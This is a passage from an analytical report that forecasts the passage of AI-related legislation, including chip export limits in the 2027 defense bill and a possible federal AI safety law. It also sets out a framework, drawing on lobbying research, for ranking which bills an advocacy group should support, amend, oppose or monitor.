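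Newsom's public criticism was the only evidence that clearly deserved more weight. The forecast after his September 17 remarks scored 0.28, compared with 0.72 for the base rate and 0.05 for the Manifold price.

A fairer test would use bills chosen before anyone knew the results. For example, a forecaster could take every AI bill that reaches the governor of California or New York in 2027, record a forecast on the day the legislature passes it, and score all the forecasts together.

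### Chip export limits in the defense bill

Two forecasts are still open as of December 5, 2026. One concerns three measures that congressional leaders plan to include in the defense bill for fiscal 2027.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventories. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

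The measures' chances rose throughout the year. In late May, Kalshi's prices implied about a one-in-four chance for congressional review of AI-chip exports and one in three for location checks. The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By July 15, Senator Jim Banks had gotten the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

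The procedure would then have given the AI Overwatch Act about a 38% chance of becoming law, found by multiplying a 95% chance that the defense bill passes by the 40% chance of surviving negotiations used for H.R. 900. Two days later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put all three measures into the defense bill. The House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's.

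In November, a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy changed the politics of chip exports. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on those exports. Johnson controls the House floor, so the ratio of 2.0 applies and raises the estimate to 55%.

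The largest change came on December 3, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, publicly supported the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *Congress moves to tighten curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), from the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the measures. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days.

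On the same day, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Steinhauser may not have known about Scott's decision, which came shortly before a hearing that morning. The 65% was the top of a range, so Steinhauser's best estimate was probably lower.

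Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from last year's defense bill, which is a reason for some caution. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the White House often pushes for changes at the stage the new measures have just completed. But this time the leaders of both chambers have agreed to include the text, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats support it, and Trump has repeatedly endorsed keeping Blackwell chips from China.

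A veto is unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants the defense bill's military spending and will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than 50 years. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto on January 1, two days before the congressional term ended.

If the bill reaches Trump after about December 22, the Congress will end before his ten days to act on it run out. He could then block the bill by not signing it, a pocket veto that Congress could not override.

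| Event by January 31, 2027 | Calculation | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defense act contains at least one of the three measures | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90% | 82–95% |
| The defense act contains all three | 0.95 × 0.85 | 81% | 68–88% |

The first number in each calculation is the chance that the defense bill becomes law in time. The second is the chance that the chip measures are in its final text. Once negotiators release that text, the second becomes 1 or 0.

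Those estimates would still count a measure that negotiators had softened. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, an earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with US permission. The revised version would also require US officials to negotiate with allies before imposing controls that apply abroad. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so these details should matter more to the company than the difference between 81% and 90%.

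The AI Overwatch Act has changed since the spring too. The May contracts described it as letting Congress review chip exports, but reports in December emphasized a ban. The bill would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, which is the subject of a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. A trader holding one of the May contracts should check whether the final text still includes the review.

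### A federal AI law in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The new Congress runs until January 2029. The second open forecast is whether it will enact a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to take safety measures, such as testing, audits or incident reports, or a law that broadly preempts state AI laws.

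The base rate for whole Congresses is a better starting point than the rate for single bills, because members will introduce many bills on these subjects and only one has to pass. By September 2026 they had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate or support the AI industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Of the 15 Congresses since 1997, four (27%) enacted one of the well-known laws listed earlier that put new duties on technology companies: the 1998 children's privacy law, FOSTA, the TikTok law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

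Adding less famous laws to the reference class would raise the rate, but the four laws already in it were all narrower than a general AI safety law would be, which is a reason to expect a lower rate for such a law.

Control of the agenda favors a safety law. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development even before the election, though a law might take time. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) says that members of the new Congress want to pass strict AI rules, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono works at the Cato Institute, which also favors light regulation, but the point about the veto holds regardless of one's views on the policy.

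Support from the leaders who control the floor has a ratio of 2.0, and opposition from the president and a major industry has a ratio of 0.2. Together they lower the forecast from 27% to 13%.

A calculation by vehicle gives a similar answer. The new Congress should pass two defense bills. Suppose each has a 95% chance of becoming law, a 35% chance that at least one chamber's version contains AI safety duties, and a 20% chance that those duties survive negotiations with a reluctant White House. The chance for each bill is then 6.7%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

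$$1-(1-0.067)^2 = 0.13$$

A separate bill or a spending package could add a few percentage points. But the two defense bills aren't independent, because the same president will negotiate over both.

Whether preemption passes depends mostly on whether Democrats can get something in return. They have little reason to support it on its own, since it would displace laws written by Democratic states such as California and New York. Trump and the industry might accept federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, much as the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed. The table separates the possible laws so that a deal containing both preemption and safety duties isn't counted twice.

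| Law enacted by the end of the next Congress | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties and broad preemption together | 6% | |
| Safety duties without broad preemption | 7% | |
| Broad preemption without safety duties | 2% | |
| Any law with safety duties | 13% | 7–25% |
| Any law with broad preemption | 8% | 4–15% |
| Either | 15% | 8–28% |

The ranges are wide because there are few precedents and the two ratios are guesses. A presidential veto threat against a bill would justify lowering the estimates for that bill only. A public offer from the White House to trade safety duties for preemption would matter much more, and could justify doubling the estimates in the first row. Without such an offer, the next strong evidence will probably come in mid-2027, when the armed services committees decide what to put in the new Congress's first defense bill.

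## Deciding how much advocacy a bill merits

An advocacy group deciding where to spend its time needs to know more than a bill's chance of passing. It also needs to know how much its own work would change that chance. A bill with a 95% chance of passing may need no help, and a bill with a 2% chance may be beyond help. The value of working on a bill is

$$V = \Delta p \times S \times c - K$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the effort changes the bill's probability of becoming law, and $S$ is the stakes, meaning the law's value in dollars or any other unit the group can compare with its costs. $c$ is the share of the law's benefits that would not have happened anyway, and $K$ is the cost of the effort, including staff time.

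Suppose a group could spend $100,000 to raise a state bill's chance of passing from 40% to 43%. The law would bring benefits worth $20 million, but half of them would come anyway because a state agency is planning a similar rule. The effort's expected net benefit is 0.03 × $20 million × 0.5 − $100,000, or $200,000. The initial 40% doesn't appear in this calculation and matters only because it affects how far the group can move the probability.

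A group can easily overestimate the benefits of its advocacy. If another group would make the same phone calls anyway, the calls add nothing to $\Delta p$. The bill might also do harm. A group that sees a 75% chance of a benefit and a 25% chance of an equally large harm should halve its estimate of the stakes.

### The same push on different bills

If a campaign adds 0.5 to a bill's log-odds, the gain in probability depends heavily on where the bill started.

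| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 62% | 12.2 |
| 95% | 97% | 1.9 |

If advocacy raises a bill's log-odds of passing by a small amount $d$, its probability of passing, $p$, rises by roughly $d \times p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%. The same increase in log-odds adds about ten times as much probability to a bill at 50% as to a bill at 2%. If the two campaigns cost the same, the stakes of the 2% bill must therefore be about ten times as high to justify equal effort.

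This comparison assumes that the same work has the same effect on every bill, which is doubtful. One meeting might win over a committee chair who has never heard of a bill, while a hundred meetings might change nothing if every member has already taken a side. Research on lobbying gives some idea of how large the effect can be and when it is larger.

### What studies of lobbying have found

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 federal issues between 1999 and 2002. They picked the issues at random from what lobbyists were working on, so the sample includes obscure disputes as well as famous ones. They followed each issue for four years, and policy hadn't changed on 58 of them by the end.

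The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on only 52% of the issues where the researchers could make the comparison. Money may still matter, because the opposing sides usually had similar resources, and only 19 issues had a large imbalance. On those 19, defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, while challengers won five of the twelve where they had it.

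Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how a side's chances over two years varied with its resources and allies. The table shows their results as log-odds, along with an estimate for the Waxman–Markey bill, a 2009 proposal to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers at emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that lobbying by all sides lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the probabilities with and without lobbying.

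| Comparison | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers go from a low to a high relative level of resources | 17% to 32% | +0.83 |
| Defenders do the same | 76% to 94% | +1.60 |
| The president's administration defends existing policy (chance of policy change) | 24% to 6% | −1.60 |
| All lobbying on Waxman–Markey (chance of enactment) | 55% to 42% | −0.52 |

"Low" and "high" here are the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources compared with its opponents'. A single group can rarely move its side from low to high. The comparison may overstate the effect of resources, since well-funded groups can choose fights they expect to win. After four years, challengers' resources were not significantly related to success.

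Lobbying by all the companies on both sides of the Waxman–Markey climate bill had an estimated net effect of about 0.5 on the bill's log-odds of passing. The two sides partly canceled each other out, so each had a larger effect than that on its own. Even so, a small advocacy group shouldn't assume that it can add 0.5 to the log-odds of a prominent federal bill.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) found much smaller effects for less famous proposals. Kang divided energy bills from the 2007–2009 Congress into 538 separate policies and tracked each one from bill to bill. Congress enacted 45 of them, or 8.4%. Kang estimates that lobbying by the coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy industries changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.054 percentage points, which at an 8.4% baseline is about 0.007 in log-odds.

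In Kang's model, the gain from spending $s$ dollars in support of a policy, with no other lobbying, is

$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,\frac{\beta s^{\gamma}}{1+\beta s^{\gamma}}$$

The estimate for $\gamma$ is about 0.29, so returns diminish quickly. Raising spending from $66,000 to $3 million, about 45 times as much, only triples the gain. Because of the $(1-p)$ term, supporters gain most when a policy would otherwise have no chance, whereas adding a fixed amount to the log-odds would have almost no effect in that case. Kang chose this equation before estimating its parameters, so neither pattern is a finding.

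Spending $3 million in support of a policy raises its chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, while spending the same amount against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass lowers its chance by 1.19 points. Kang's introduction mentions a change of 1.2 points for $3 million without explaining that the figure applies to opponents, so a supporter who relied on it would overestimate the effect by a factor of about 24. The opposition estimate is uncertain, and the gap between the two sides disappears when Kang uses a different equation.

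Kang nevertheless estimates average returns of 137–152% on lobbying, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to an industry coalition. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. Changing a policy's chance of enactment by less than 0.1 percentage points would produce the estimated return. But the model assumes that each coalition spends until the last dollar only breaks even. If returns diminish, earlier dollars must have earned more, so the high average partly follows from that assumption.

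Evidence from state legislatures also suggests that opposition is more effective than support. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of which groups supported or opposed each bill. Lobbying, especially against a bill, predicted what happened to it, but didn't win committee members' votes. This suggests the other explanation the paper tested, that lobbyists affect whether a bill advances at all. A bill has to get through every stage to become law, so opponents need to stop it at only one.

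How much advocacy changes a bill's chances also depends on who is advocating. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides can cancel out even though a few well-established groups often get what they want. The average effect of an industry's lobbying is therefore a poor estimate of the effect a new AI policy group would have.

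### Experiments on legislators

Randomized experiments avoid the problem that lobbyists choose where to spend their effort. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. Legislators who received calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Receiving 65 calls had no more effect than receiving 22.

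An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a gain of 20 points from about three messages per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay in favor of such campaigns. That experiment used email in the 2000s, and the effect may have shrunk since then. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that sending ten thousand emails now costs about as much as sending a hundred, and that form letters have flooded legislators' inboxes. Bergan also expects smaller effects on prominent issues that divide the parties, and many of the major AI bills involve such issues.

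Changing some votes may not change whether a bill passes. For example, a bill might need 51 votes in a 100-member chamber where 45 members will certainly vote yes, 45 will certainly vote no, and each of the other ten has a 50% chance of voting yes. If those ten decide independently, the bill has a 38% chance of passing. Calls that raise each undecided member's chance of voting yes to 62% raise the bill's chance to 68%. The same calls would not affect whether the bill passes if 55 members were already certain to vote yes, or if leaders never scheduled a vote. If there is only a 10% chance that leaders will schedule one, the 30-point gain shrinks to 3 points. Calls to ordinary members before a floor vote will therefore usually matter less than persuading whoever controls the calendar.

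*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, that tested whether lobbyists' expertise changes legislators' public positions. In the first, a disabled veteran and veterans' advocate met legislators to explain bills chosen at random from a set of 16. In the others, a college's lobbyist or the president of a trade association sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

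| Experiment | Measure of support | Not lobbied | Lobbied | Adjusted effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, 2016 | Cosponsored the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| Education, 2016 | Tweeted support | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| Education, 2017 | Tweeted support | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| Education, 2018 | Tweeted support | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the effects was statistically significant. The margin of error in the veterans experiment includes a gain of about 3 points but not one of 12. A legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills they heard about. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but after adjustment for differences between the bills, the staffer's effect was 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could also be due to chance.

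The experiments didn't test much of what lobbyists do. The education experiments excluded party leaders, and the 2018 one also excluded holders of key committee posts, because the lobbyists couldn't risk not lobbying them. All the bills and budget items had already been drafted, and Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are setting the agenda, writing a bill or amending it in committee.

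Legislators may respond more to their own voters' opinions than to policy research. In a New Mexico experiment described in Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent district results to a random half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. If the public agrees with its position, a group with $50,000 might therefore do better to poll the districts of a few undecided members than to send the whole chamber another policy brief.

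### How long a win lasts

How much a bill's passage matters depends on how long the law would stay in force, and on whether supporters would win later if they lost this time. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract of a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on both questions. Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Because chance largely decides a very close vote, policies that barely passed should be similar to those that barely failed. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

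A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. About half of the passed policies still in force would therefore have been in force anyway, which makes $c$ about 0.5 at 100 years. In the first few years $c$ is closer to 1, because the losing side hasn't had time to try again. Freitas-Groff's explanation for why outcomes tend to last is that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote.

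Supporters of failed measures try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that towns where a land conservation measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums. A failed state AI bill is even easier to revive, since a sponsor can usually reintroduce it the next year. If a law would bring $5 million in benefits a year for ten years, but supporters would certainly win three years later anyway, passing it now gains only the first three years of benefits, or $15 million instead of $50 million.

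AI laws may also be less durable than the policies in Freitas-Groff's data. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect, and Congress could override many state laws at once. A law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power may become irrelevant as developers learn to train powerful models with less. A group should therefore count perhaps five or ten years of benefits from an AI law, even if it has no end date.

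### The case for working on unlikely bills

Supporters of long-shot bills argue that passage in the current session is only part of the benefit. Other legislators can borrow a failed bill's text, and its sponsors have text ready to attach when a bill likely to pass comes along. Leaders can also replace a minor bill's text with an entirely different proposal while keeping its number. Of the 440 failed energy bills in Kang's data, 87 contained policies that Congress enacted in other legislation. In California, SB 1047 failed but led to SB 53.

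A campaign can also build a coalition before the bill has a realistic chance of becoming law. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied began before their initial two-year study period and continued after it. Policy had changed on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after four. One campaign for health insurance to cover newborn hearing tests won only 22 small federal grants to states, but its supporters saw them as a first step.

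Campaigns for unlikely bills can also be worth funding, even if most of the bills fail. Suppose a group spends $200,000 on each of 50 bills that have a 2% chance of becoming law. If each campaign adds 0.5 to a bill's log-odds, the group should expect 0.63 extra laws for its $10 million, so it breaks even if each extra law brings about $16 million in benefits that wouldn't have happened anyway. If each campaign adds only 0.1, the group should expect 0.1 extra laws, and each would have to bring about $97 million in such benefits. National rules for AI developers could plausibly be worth more than either amount.

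But this group would find it very hard to tell whether its campaigns were working. The expected number of laws from the 50 bills is about one without the campaigns and 1.6 with the stronger push, so two laws would be unsurprising in either case. Benefits such as coalitions and text for later bills are even harder to check, because almost any defeat can count as groundwork for a future win. For example, allies of American farm groups that wanted to sell more food to Cuba reintroduced a trade bill in every Congress from 2001 until at least 2007 without coming close to passing it.

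The 87 failed energy bills are weaker evidence of indirect benefits than they seem. A policy appeared in three bills on average, so if one became law, the other two could count as failed bills with successful ideas even if nobody had read them. A group that expects indirect benefits should list what would count as one, such as a committee chair agreeing to sponsor the next version or a named provision appearing in another bill by a certain date. If nothing on the list happens in two sessions, the group should stop counting those benefits.

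Advocates and legislators have limited attention. Spending an hour on each of 2026's state AI bills would take one person about nine months. A lobbyist who asks a friendly legislator to push a hopeless bill may be less likely to get help with a promising one. A large campaign can also attract opponents who would otherwise have ignored the bill, which may be one reason Baumgartner and colleagues found most opposing sides evenly matched.

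Unlikely bills can still merit cheap help with drafting and introductions to possible sponsors, but these objections count against advertising campaigns and large fly-ins for bills that no committee chair wants.

### Amending a likely bill and blocking a harmful one

A bill that will almost certainly pass can still be worth a lot of work if its text could change. The value of seeking an amendment is

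$$V = p \times \Delta a \times S_a \times c - K$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the bill passes, $\Delta a$ is the change in the chance that it includes the amendment, and $S_a$ is the value of the amendment alone. Suppose a bill has a 90% chance of passing, and lobbying could raise the chance of an amendment from 20% to 30%. If the amendment is worth $10 million and wouldn't happen without the bill, the effort is worth $900,000 before costs. Raising the same bill's chance of passing by ten points would require making its passage certain.

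An amendment can also affect whether the bill passes. If adding the text in this example lowered the bill's chance of passing from 90% to 70%, a group that valued the rest of the bill at $50 million would lose an expected $10 million by getting its amendment adopted, more than the amendment itself is worth. But governors and committee chairs often ask for changes in exchange for their support, so some amendments make a bill both weaker and more likely to pass.

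For a harmful bill, $S$ is the harm avoided and $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the bill's chance of passing. The research gives some reason to expect opposition to change that chance more than support does. But if a bill has a 5% chance, opponents can lower it by at most five percentage points, and the sponsor may bring the bill back next year. If it has a 95% chance, a group may do more good by seeking an exemption or a later starting date than by trying to stop the bill. The group should choose between these approaches early, because sponsors have little reason to negotiate wording with someone who will oppose the bill anyway.

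### Ranking four bills

Imagine a group with $500,000 to spend and four AI bills to consider:

- **Licensing:** a federal bill requiring government approval before companies release the most powerful AI models.
- **Incidents:** a state bill requiring developers to report serious safety incidents.
- **Purchasing:** a state bill setting rules for agencies that buy AI, to which the group could add a requirement for independent testing.
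- **Immunity:** a state bill protecting AI developers from most lawsuits, which the group considers harmful.

The table assumes that advocacy shifts the log-odds by 0.1 for every choice, a value between Kang's average of 0.007 and the 0.52 for all lobbying on Waxman–Markey. The probabilities, stakes and costs are invented.

| Choice | Chance now | Change in points | Stakes | $c$ | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
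| Support licensing | 2% | +0.21 | $2 billion | 0.8 | $500,000 | $2.79 million |
| Support incidents | 50% | +2.50 | $200 million | 0.5 | $225,000 | $2.27 million |
| Oppose immunity | 30% | −2.06 | $150 million | 0.7 | $225,000 | $1.94 million |
| Amend purchasing | 20% for the amendment | +1.57 | $100 million | 0.7 | $50,000 | $1.05 million |
| Support purchasing | 95% | +0.45 | $50 million | 0.2 | $50,000 | about zero |

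The amendment's 1.57 points already account for the 95% chance that the purchasing bill passes. Supporting that bill as written is worth almost nothing, although it is by far the most likely of the four to become law.

The licensing bill ranks first because its stakes are high, but supporting it would use the whole $500,000 budget. The same money would pay for supporting the incidents bill, opposing the immunity bill and amending the purchasing bill, for a total value of $5.25 million. Choosing licensing instead would make sense only if the group believed that the campaign's indirect benefits, such as a stronger coalition, were worth about another $2.5 million.

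Small changes in the assumptions also affect the ranking of individual choices. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | New value | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing stakes are 16% lower | $2.26 million | Licensing falls to second |
| Licensing has a 1% chance instead of 2% | $1.16 million | Licensing falls to third |
| The push on licensing is half as strong | $1.11 million | Licensing falls to third |
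| Licensing has a 25% chance of doing equal harm | $1.15 million | Licensing falls to third |
| Opposition to immunity has twice the push | $4.00 million | Immunity rises to first |
| $c$ for incidents is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | $0.77 million | Incidents falls to fourth |

Nobody can estimate the stakes of a national licensing system to within 16%, so the group shouldn't put much weight on that bill ranking first. Doubling every cost, or doubling every push, leaves the order unchanged. But if every push were a tenth as strong, still slightly stronger than Kang's average, supporting licensing would lose about $185,000 and only the amendment would clearly be worth its cost. The group should therefore spend some time checking whether its lobbying has any effect, for example by contacting a random half of the undecided legislators first and comparing how many from each half agree to cosponsor.

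### A rule for sorting bills

A group following hundreds of bills can't run this calculation for all of them every week, but it can sort them into four categories and recalculate when something important changes. Colorado already uses similar categories, requiring lobbyists' clients to report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). Of 215 clients that tracked a Colorado bill on paid family leave, 35 supported it and nearly twice as many opposed it, The Colorado Sun reported. Most of the 215 were monitoring the bill or trying to amend it.

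| Category | When a bill belongs there | Reconsider it when |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Even optimistic estimates give a negative value | New text raises the stakes, or a larger bill absorbs the text |
| Monitor | Work would be worthwhile if the bill advanced | A chair schedules a markup, a leader promises floor time, or the bill misses a firm deadline |
| Comment | A letter, testimony or suggested wording is worth its small cost, but a campaign isn't | A few undecided people now control the result, or the text becomes final |
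| Campaign | The value stays positive with the push and stakes both halved, and the money has no better use | The result becomes nearly certain, or another law does the same job |

In the example, the group would campaign for the incidents bill and against the immunity bill, comment on the purchasing bill, and monitor the licensing bill. The licensing bill would still have a positive value if its push and stakes were both halved, but the other three bills are a better use of the budget. If a Senate committee scheduled a markup of the licensing bill, the group should recalculate.

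The events that should change a bill's priority depend on the legislature. Release from California's suspense file is a reason to raise a bill's priority, but a committee hearing in Colorado isn't. A Texas House bill that misses the May floor deadline should get lower priority.

Waiting for one of these events can save money. For H.R. 900, the invented incident-reporting bill, suppose $100,000 of lobbying could raise the text's chance of surviving the final defense bill negotiations from 40% to 50%. If the group commits the money on June 1, 2028, before either chamber's defense bill contains the text, the total probability rises by 2.8 points. If it waits until a chamber has included the text, the same lobbying adds 7.9 points. On June 1, the text had a 35% chance of getting that far, so waiting produces the same expected gain for about a third of the expected cost. However, lobbying to get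 the text into a chamber's bill should begin before the armed services committees' markups.
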